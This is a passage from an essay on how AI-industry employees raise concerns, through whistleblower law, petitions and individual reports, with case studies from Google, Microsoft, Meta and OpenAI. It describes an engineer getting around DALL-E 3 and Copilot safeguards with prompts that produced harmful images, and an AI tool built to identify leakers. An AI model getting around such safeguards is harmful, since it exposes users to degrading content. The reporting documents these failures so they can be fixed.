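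Critics often object that rewards encourage false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the harm depends on how many false reports succeed. If the office often penalised innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because obeying it would no longer protect them. A good office can prevent this by checking reports carefully, but that takes a lot of work. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and rewarded 47 people. Many of those awards were probably for older tips, so these figures don't give a success rate, but it would be risky for a worker to plan her finances around a reward.

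Money could also weaken the moral motives that most whistleblowers seem to have. The experimental evidence conflicts, and Beri and Baker conclude only that the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Colleagues and jurors may trust a whistleblower less if she stands to make millions. But a person who reports for moral reasons may still need money to pay her mortgage after losing her job.

Rewards might also tempt people to skip the internal channel, or to wait while the violation and the possible penalty grow. To discourage both, the SEC's rules let it pay more to someone who used the internal channel and less to someone who delayed unreasonably. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC also treats her report as if she had made it on the day she reported internally. However, the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't protect her from retaliation until she reports to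 the SEC.

The size of the penalty limits the size of a whistleblower's reward. SB 53 offers no reward and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Even if California paid 30% of that, the most the SEC pays, the worker would get at most $300,000 for one violation, a little over half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Higher penalties would allow larger rewards, but the reward has to stay below the penalty. Otherwise, a company and an employee could arrange a violation, collect the reward and split the profit.

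Beri and Baker also suggest introducing rewards gradually, because companies might use a very generous programme as an argument against audits. A more basic limitation is that rewards are paid from penalties, and a lawful danger leads to no penalty. Rewards could therefore help uncover a falsified safety report, but they would do little for an employee worried about users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. She would benefit more from better protection and from grants that pay her legal fees whether or not anyone has broken the law.

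### Secrets and false alarms

Companies worry that whistleblower laws will expose their secrets. LawAI agrees that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would go too far, because a company could then get a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them.

LawAI proposes a government office or hotline that can handle sensitive reports securely, and notes that companies would have less to fear if this were the only protected route. But workers would then have no protected alternative if the office ignored them. The EU's approach is better on this point because it protects people who report a breach publicly after the authorities have failed to act.

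Secrecy can also harm the public. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whistleblowing can counterbalance companies' use of trade secrecy to keep biased algorithms from scrutiny. She notes that courts too often deny defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence used to convict them. Without a whistleblower, people outside the company may have no way to learn about a fault in such software.

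False alarms are a reasonable worry too, since an employee may see one bad test and not the fix that followed. After several mistaken warnings, officials may start to ignore accurate ones. The employee can reduce this risk by stating what she doesn't know and what evidence would prove her wrong. In the chatbot case, the evaluator could write that she hasn't seen test results from the past two months. If the city's investigator repeats the test and second-language speakers now get wrong answers only 5% of the time, the company can show that it has fixed the chatbot, though it still has to explain the old figure.

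## What staff have changed by acting together

A worker acting alone can do little about a harm that breaks no law. If her colleagues share her concern, they can pressure the company together, and management will find it harder to punish 500 people than one.

### The means, and why numbers help

The mildest method is to ask a question at a company meeting, ideally one that many colleagues have voted for. A petition goes to management and usually stays inside the company, while an open letter, such as the Right to Warn letter, also reaches customers, legislators and possible recruits.

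Employees can also refuse particular work. In 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and management postponed the feature. A union can organise any of these actions, and it has the staff and money to sustain them for years.

The most drastic step staff can take together is to quit or threaten to. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within five days. Because the board's job was to oversee him, the episode shows that staff can also use their collective power to weaken oversight.

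Signing a letter is safer when more people sign. Suppose a company is willing to lose five people over a dispute and picks them at random from the signatories. Each person's chance of being picked is one in four if 20 people signed, and one in 800 if 4,000 did. In practice the company won't choose at random, and the organisers face much more risk than the person who signed last. Organisers can protect early signatories by keeping the letter private until, say, 200 people have signed. They can also leave the names off, as more than 1,000 Amazon employees did in a November 2025 letter about the company's AI plans, though readers then have to trust that the signatures are real.

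### Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer that dismisses them for doing so breaks the law. Dismissed employees have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay. An employee who speaks for a group or tries to start one can also be protected, but someone with a purely personal complaint is not.

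The Act doesn't cover independent contractors, government staff, managers or supervisors. A supervisor is anyone with real authority to, for example, hire, discipline or direct other workers, so many research leads have no protection. The Act covers data labellers employed by an American outsourcing firm, but not freelance labellers. It also doesn't protect people who work abroad, such as Google DeepMind's staff in London or content moderators in Nairobi.

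Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. Section 7 covers employees who fully strike over working conditions, but generally not those who refuse one task while doing the rest of their job, or who occupy an office as a group. Employers can usually ban organising on company email if they apply the same rule to other personal use.

It is uncertain whether the law protects employees who protest about a product's effects on other people, because the protest has to be connected with their own interests as employees. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that protection can extend to political causes outside the workplace, such as the minimum wage, but that at some point the connection becomes too weak. In 1953, it ruled against technicians whom a television station had dismissed for handing out leaflets that attacked its programmes. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the station,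 but the leaflets didn't mention it.

Suppose the evaluators of the benefits chatbot write to management that the release schedule makes them sign test results they haven't had time to check. Section 7 probably protects them, because the complaint concerns their own work. It may not protect them if they write only that claimants are losing money. They can make both points in one letter, but they should explain how the claimants' losses are connected to their working conditions. If they also suspect that the company is breaking the law, they should say so, because whistleblower laws may then protect them as well.

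### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed a contract to supply the Pentagon's Project Maven with AI that analysed footage from US military drones. The following spring, employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to object. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces part of the letter. The signatories wanted Google to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also warned that the contract would make it harder for Google to compete for talent.

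About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed their own petition, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

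The employees had won a lot, though less than they asked for. In *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) refused to cancel the existing contract on the grounds that the company "honors its contracts". The principles also left Google free to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and recruitment. But in October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit the principles.

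The weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025, Google replaced the 2018 text with three broad tenets and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that AI had become far more widespread since 2018, that there was a global competition for AI leadership, and that democracies should lead. It still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Because the pledge was only company policy, management could remove it without consulting the staff who had fought for it. Future petitioners could ask for a notice period, such as 90 days' warning to staff and the public before any change.

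Project Maven also continued without Google. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Palantir now sells it and that the US military has used it with Anthropic's Claude to select targets in the conflict with Iran. Employees who did not want to take part got what they wanted for several years, but those who hoped to stop the project failed.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A group of Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform) opposed the company's sale of cloud services to Israel. In October 2024, Microsoft dismissed two members of the group hours after they held an unauthorised lunchtime vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*).

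Microsoft carried out an internal review of the employees' concerns and hired an outside firm, and together they interviewed dozens of employees. In May 2025, the company announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers (Microsoft, 2025).

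On 6 August, The Guardian reported with two Israeli outlets that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure to store huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, the company opened a second review, overseen by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the new allegations were "additional and precise".

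Meanwhile, the protests grew. Activists set up an encampment at the headquarters, and on 26 August demonstrators occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. LeadDev reports that police arrested seven people, including two Microsoft engineers. The company dismissed both engineers and then two more employees who had joined the protests, according to The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025). Section 7 would have given little protection to those who occupied the office, even if the dispute had been about pay.

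Microsoft's next decision came on 25 September (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. To protect the customer's privacy, the reviewers had searched Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages rather than the customer's data. They had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

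It is hard to tell how much of this the staff achieved. Smith thanked The Guardian but did not credit the protesters. Some of the newspaper's sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access. The sequence of events supports his account, since the first review, based on general concerns, found nothing, while the second, based on specific allegations, found evidence within six weeks. But employees' concerns had helped to prompt the first review, and The Guardian also used leaked Microsoft documents, so insiders contributed to its reports too. Staff who want their company to investigate something should therefore name the customer, the service and the rule they think someone is breaking, if they can.

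Microsoft's decision fell well short of the group's demand, as it disabled only certain services and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the phone calls out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's story, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. At least six employees had lost their jobs over the protests by then.

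### OpenAI staff and the Brockman donation

The OpenAI case was a dispute about lobbying, not an assessment finding, and no product changed as a result. But it illustrates how much influence some staff now have over their executives.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. Super PACs are US political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman called the donation personal, but some employees criticised it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

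OpenAI distanced itself from the committee before Brockman did. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on the subject for staff on 1 June 2026. The post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), stated that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the committee had become, and that he had no plans to give more. The public learned of his message only on 30 September, from The New York Times.

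In July, a group of employees also said they would give more than $200,000 of their own money to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups that backed him. Bores was a New York congressional candidate who supported states' right to regulate AI safety, and Brockman wanted him to lose.

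The Guardrails Alliance attributed Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. But the group has an interest in seeming influential, and Brockman had doubts of his own, saying in a May interview that he didn't agree with all of the committee's spending decisions. His Slack message is better evidence that staff influenced him, because in it he said he regretted the effect on them. But he wrote only that he had no plans to donate "at this time", so he could still give the money later. The committee could also operate without it, since the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had given $50 million.

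### The Google letter that failed

Less than two months before Brockman's message, Google employees had tried to repeat their success of 2018. On 27 April 2026, more than 600 of them asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They argued that nobody at Google would be able to see how the military used its models. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). (People that senior would probably count as supervisors or managers, so section 7 would not protect them.)

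Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers consider that wording unenforceable. Google has no right to veto lawful uses and agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

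Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, spoke to current and former employees about why this letter failed when the one in 2018 had worked. Much had changed in eight years:

| Condition | Maven, 2018 | Classified work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000, about 5% of the workforce | About 1,000 by early May, or roughly 0.5% |
| Timing | The contract had almost a year left and would then expire | Google signed on the day of the letter |
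| Competitors | Google was the Pentagon's partner on the project | OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms |
| Risk of refusing | Mainly the loss of future contracts | The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing |
| Internal communication | Active mailing lists and an internal social network | Google had closed the network and many of the lists, and some staff never heard about the letter |
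| Job market | Companies competed for engineers | Layoffs and automation had weakened employees' position |

Competitors and the risk of refusing probably mattered most. Google could please its staff in 2018 by letting a contract expire, but in 2026 it had just seen the government order its defence contractors to stop using a rival's products. A few thousand more signatures might not have outweighed that risk.

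Protest had some effect at OpenAI, despite the pressure to accept the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI had agreed to a similar deal in February, the same month the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and Nolan describes a much stronger reaction there than at Google. Employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The boycott may explain much of the difference, because Google's deal attracted far less public attention. Staff who write to management may therefore get further if customers care about the issue and find out in time.

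Some DeepMind staff in London are trying a slower method by seeking union recognition. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the lab voted by 98% to seek recognition for the CWU and another union, Unite, according to Computer Weekly. Fortune (2026) quotes Google's reply that there had been no vote to unionise. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people, but the 98% is a share of existing CWU members, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,000 want a union. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that on 20 May 2026 the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

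Even if the unions win recognition, they would normally have a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, so Google could refuse to discuss military contracts. Recognition would still give staff elected representatives and a way to reach all their colleagues, which Google employees lacked in 2026.

### Why elite researchers have influence

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 2 October, attributes employees' influence mostly to scarcity. Frontier developers need highly specialised researchers to build better models, and very few people have the skills. Competition for these researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Many researchers also have favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to criticise the industry on X. One OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise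 safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

These researchers and other employees say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. OpenAI says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Other sources told Curi that executives across the industry had also adapted to a political backlash and now expected some regulation anyway. All three explanations could be partly true, and employees have a reason to emphasise their own role.

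This influence has limits. OpenAI announced the dismissal of its three safety researchers the day after the public learned of Brockman's decision. Researchers may also become less scarce if AI takes over more of the research. Like anyone else with power, they can be wrong or self-interested, and neither they nor the executives they disagree with are elected. Some officials in Washington complain that AI companies keep changing their position on regulation, and one source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

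### Moderators, contractors and data workers

People who moderate content, label data or rate a chatbot's answers have little of this influence, because a company can replace them quickly and often doesn't employ them directly. In August 2025, the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some alleged retaliation. Google responded that they were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, so they could not bargain with the company whose products they worked on.

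These workers need to act together more than researchers do, because one of them quitting puts little pressure on a company. In May 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had worked on content and data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT through outsourcing firms voted to form a union. A union that covers several outsourcing firms is harder for a client to avoid than a union at one firm, but the client can still move the work to another country.

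In the United States, moderators have a better legal position than researchers in one respect. When a group of moderators complains that violent material is making them ill, the complaint is about their own working conditions, which section 7 clearly covers if they are employees. The complaint can also reveal a problem with the product, such as filters letting more of this material through. A researcher would find it much harder to connect a chatbot's effect on lonely users with her own job.

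Researchers could use some of their influence on behalf of these workers. The next open letter from a frontier developer's staff could ask the company to let contractors use its reporting channel without going to their own employer first. It could also ask for a clause in every labelling contract that bans the supplier from punishing anyone who reports a harm, and for an independent review whenever the company ends a contract soon after such a report. These requests would cost the company far less than giving up a military contract, so management might be more willing to agree to them.

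## What individual reports have changed

A petition needs hundreds of names, but companies have also changed course after a report from one insider or a small group. It is tempting to credit the report each time, though the company might have made the change anyway. Seven cases are well enough documented to compare, using the same five questions:

- What did someone find, and how?
- Whom did they tell, and when?
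- What changed?
- How strong is the evidence that the report caused the change?
- What happened to the worker?

Whether a report caused a change is the hardest thing to judge, because companies seldom admit that an insider changed their minds. The evidence is good when the change follows within days and matches the details of the report, but much weaker when other people were already asking for the same thing.

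### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In December 2023, Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, was testing OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 on his own initiative when he found a way around some of its safeguards. As he kept testing, he found that Microsoft's Copilot Designer, which used the same model, added harmful content even to harmless requests. When he typed only "car accident", one picture showed a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car.

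In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) describes whom he told about his findings. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain later. He deleted it and, by his account, never got an explanation. In January he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. In February he posted his findings on an internal forum, where they received more than 70,000 views.

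On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the board committee and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and shared both letters with CNBC in advance. He sent the committee more than 200 examples of concerning images. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer. When the company refused, he had asked it to at least add warnings and change the Android app's age rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

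Two days later, Copilot was refusing several of the prompts that CNBC had written about, including requests for teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles and the prompt "pro choice", which had produced pictures of demons (The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024)). But CNBC found that "car accident" still returned pools of blood and mutated faces, and "automobile accident" women in lacy clothing on top of battered cars. Microsoft had blocked particular phrases without fixing the underlying fault, and it never took the product off the market.

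The evidence that going public caused these changes is strong, because the blocked phrases matched the news story and three months of internal reports had not got them blocked. The effect of Jones's letters is harder to separate from that of CNBC's own work, since its reporters had recreated the images themselves. Microsoft said only that it was continuously monitoring and adjusting its filters. According to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, Microsoft and OpenAI both said that they had promptly investigated his concern and found no problem with the existing safeguards, though they may have meant only the original bypass.

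Jones's description of the internal channel may be more useful to other companies than his pictures. The address for reporting concerns to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI forwarded messages to five employees. He received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that reports about the product sent to that address never reached the product team. He also tried the company's system for security incidents, but was told that the matter was outside its remit, and the case was closed. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that Microsoft responded publicly by recommending its "robust internal reporting channels".

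Jones asked the board committee for an independent review of these channels. He kept his job, but AIWI found no public information on whether the board or the FTC acted on any of his requests.

### Frances Haugen and Instagram Kids

Haugen disclosed other people's findings. She was a product manager at Facebook, now called Meta, where she worked on civic misinformation and later on counter-espionage. Instagram's staff did the research on teenagers, using focus groups, online surveys and diary studies in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers with the company's data on how long each person used the app and what they saw.

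On 14 September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), which reported results from Facebook's internal research on Instagram. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, though the research behind that figure concerned girls who already had such issues. Two of Facebook's researchers told the newspaper that some samples were small and that causation was not always clear. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited it.

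The files also show that Facebook tried hiding the count of "likes" on photos because teenagers had said that the count on their photos made them anxious. Users' well-being did not measurably improve. Facebook still offered the option to hide the count in May 2021, after senior executives argued that it would make the company look good.

Haugen had gathered the documents before she resigned, according to Business Insider. The nonprofit Whistleblower Aid filed her disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). In them, she alleged that Facebook had misled investors about matters including its effects on teenagers' mental health. She then testified to the Senate in October and the House in December.

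The clearest change was that Facebook paused its work on a version of Instagram for children under 13, before Frances Haugen had revealed her identity. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Wall Street Journal for its 14 September story that the work was continuing, but he paused it on 27 September. In *Pausing 'Instagram Kids' and Building Parental Supervision Tools*, Mosseri (2021) denied that the project was a bad idea and disputed the Journal's account of the research, but acknowledged that the reporting had raised a lot of questions.

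The timing makes it likely that the leak contributed, but state attorneys general had already objected to the plan. Pausing the product was also an easy concession because nobody was using it yet, and the pause did not change the existing app, which the research was about. Mosseri's statement also mentioned a feature that would encourage users to take a break. The leak deserves less credit for that, since Facebook's researchers had told the Journal they were already testing the idea.

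AIWI also credits Haugen with significantly influencing the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. Both were already in draft when the documents became public, so at most she helped shape the final versions or win support for them. Her request to Congress was different. *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), submitted to the House, calls for outsiders to be able to investigate Facebook's products and audit what the company says about them.

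Frances Haugen had already left Facebook when she came forward, so the company could no longer dismiss her. She could still have faced a lawsuit over the documents she had disclosed, which may be part of what she meant when she told the House that she was speaking at great personal risk.

### The leaked rules for Meta's chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. One rule allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025)). A letter to Meta from Senator Markey's office cites Reuters' finding that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. An employee who objected to the rule would therefore have had to challenge the people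 who normally review such rules.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* attributes the leak to an unnamed Meta employee. It is unclear whether that person had complained internally first, but Nick Clegg, who used to run Meta's global affairs, had raised a similar concern with colleagues. According to a news story carried by LexisNexis, he worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the company's AI companions and asked whether this was "really what we want these products to be known for". In April 2025, the Journal had also reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of all ages.

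Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the inclusion of the passages an error and said it had removed them (Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*). AIWI lists further consequences, including a letter to AI companies from 44 state attorneys general, a Senate investigation, an FTC inquiry and an overhaul of Meta's policies on teenagers and chatbots.

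This is the strongest evidence in any of the seven cases that a report caused a change. Reuters could quote the exact sentence that was wrong, and Meta could not easily defend it or blame a misunderstanding. The sentence had stayed in place after Clegg's warning and the April story. But deleting a rule does not prove that the chatbots behave differently. Showing that would require testing them with accounts registered to teenagers and repeating the test after each model update.

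The employee's name has not become public. Staying anonymous may become harder, because companies can use AI to look for leakers. AIWI cites a February 2026 report that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. According to the report, the security team gave it news stories, and it identified which employees could have seen the leaked information.

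### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that summarised The Wall Street Journal's story, some employees thought the messages pointed to real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. Fortune (2026), summarising the same story, wrote that the staff themselves decided not to. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police.

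On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Most of the victims were children at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The day after the shooting, it had a meeting with provincial officials that had been arranged before the attack, and the province says the company did not mention the account (Seek Your Sounds).

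The public learned of the ban and the internal debate about ten days after the shooting. OpenAI said the messages had not met its threshold for a referral, a credible or imminent plan to cause serious physical harm. Canadian ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa on 24 February and called the meeting disappointing. Two days later, the company announced a series of immediate steps, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, said that under its current approach OpenAI would refer the June account to the police (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*). In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town. DW reported that David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

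The deaths, the news coverage and the pressure from ministers led to the new rule, after the employees' warning alone had not produced one in eight months. The warning still mattered because it showed that people inside the company had recognised the danger in time to act on it. Without it, OpenAI could have presented the case as unforeseeable.

OpenAI said it tries to avoid over-enforcement because an unexpected police visit can be distressing, which is a fair reason for a high threshold. Suppose the company flags 1,000 such accounts a year and one of those users goes on to attack someone. Referring them all would also send the police to the homes of 999 people who would not have attacked anyone, and some of those visits would go badly. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the actual attack.

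But the ban was a poor substitute for a referral. OpenAI lost its best way to monitor a user who had worried its own staff, and it told nobody who could check on her. She opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the police had named her. A written decision with a review date might have prompted somebody to look for a second account.

Press reports do not name the employees who wanted to call the police.

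### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive and its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had objected internally to adult mode, the plan to let ChatGPT write erotica, after Altman announced it in October 2025. Accounts of what she said, and to whom, come mainly from unnamed sources who spoke to the Journal.

OpenAI dismissed a top safety executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode" after she took a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*). She called the allegation "absolutely false" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*). Outsiders don't have enough evidence to say who is right.

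In March 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's adult mode on hold indefinitely, and reports give at least three reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI told reporters that it was focusing on other products, the same reason it gave for closing its video app Sora that week, according to TechSpot. OpenAI also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do (Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026)).

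Beiermeister's objection may have encouraged others, but she had been gone for more than two months by the time of the reversal. The company's eight wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, and investors also had doubts. The evidence that she caused the reversal is therefore weak. The reversal also doesn't settle the dispute about her dismissal, because the company could have come round to her view later, for commercial reasons for example, whether it dismissed her for her objection or for something unrelated.

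### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020, Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and wrote a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models, including racial bias, misuse and the environmental impact of training them. Her manager approved it and she submitted it to a conference. Information Age reports that 28 colleagues had reviewed it by then.

Executives later told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked what was wrong with it and who objected, so that she could revise it. As AIWI's *Timnit Gebru* recounts, she then offered to take her name off if Google told her who had given the feedback and agreed to a more transparent review process. Otherwise, she would leave after handing over her work. She also criticised the company in an email to an internal group for women and their allies. Google replied that it accepted her resignation and,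 partly because of that email, would not let her stay for the handover. She said that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including ways to reduce the harms it described (Fortune (2020)). He also said that the authors had not allowed the required two weeks for review. His first criticism may have been fair, but it was a reason to revise the paper, and Gebru had asked for the details she needed to do so. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

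About 7,000 people, including some 2,700 Google employees, signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai apologised for the circumstances of her departure. In February 2021, after an internal investigation, Google changed how it reviewed sensitive research and handled employees' exits, and planned to link some executives' pay to diversity goals. It did not publish the investigation's results, according to The Verge's *After firing a top AI ethicist*. On the same day, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct by moving emails outside the company, and she said she had been looking for files about Gebru's case.

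Google announced these changes after investigating Gebru's departure, in response to how it had treated her and not to what the paper said about language models. Google was already using a language model in its search engine and went on to build much larger ones. A conference did publish the paper, which became one of the best-known criticisms of the technology.

Gebru lost her job and suffered online harassment. She later founded a research institute with more than $3.7 million from foundations. That is a much better outcome than most dismissed employees could expect, and it depended on the reputation she had built before the dispute.

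### Microsoft's sales to oil companies

Holly and Will Alpine both worked on sustainability at Microsoft, Will as a product manager for responsible AI. They objected to Microsoft selling AI and cloud services that help oil companies find and extract more oil. *Microsoft's Application of AI to Accelerate Oil & Gas Expansion*, by the environmental group Stand.earth, gives the example of an ExxonMobil subsidiary that aimed to produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day with Microsoft's help. Stand.earth estimates that this could add 6.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The net effect on the climate would be smaller if the extra oil partly replaced oil from other producers.

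Holly Alpine learned about the contracts from a colleague in 2019 and spent years raising concerns about them inside the company. Other employees were worried too. At a staff meeting in September 2019, one asked Satya Nadella, the chief executive, whether the sales were ethical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tech's eco-pledges aren't slowing its pursuit of Big Oil* (2019).

Microsoft adopted a set of principles for its energy business, and Sustainable Times' *Ex-Microsoft Employees Warn of AI's Role in Accelerating Fossil Fuel Growth* credits the Alpines' advocacy with some change. The Alpines consider the principles far too weak because they ignore the emissions from burning the oil that Microsoft's customers sell. The contracts continued, and in 2024 the couple left Microsoft, started a campaign called Enabled Emissions and took their criticism to the press. Former employees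 have also filed a shareholder resolution asking Microsoft to disclose the risks of this business. Drilled published an investigation based partly on internal documents, and notes that Holly Alpine spoke on the record despite concerns about legal risks.

Selling software to an oil company is legal, so the campaigners had no regulator to take their original finding to. A former insider therefore argues in a Fortune commentary (2024) that Microsoft's environmental claims mislead shareholders, employees and customers. Securities and consumer law can address misleading claims, but it would require Microsoft to be honest about the contracts, not to end them.

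Microsoft also had competitors. If it had withdrawn, an oil company could have turned to Amazon or Google, so even a successful campaign might have reduced Microsoft's involvement without reducing oil production.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Written evidence | Request | Outside audience | Legal duty the company may have broken | Change, and evidence that the report caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
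| Copilot Designer | More than 200 images | Withdraw it, or add warnings and raise the age rating | Press, FTC, Congress | Not to mislead consumers | Some prompts blocked; strong |
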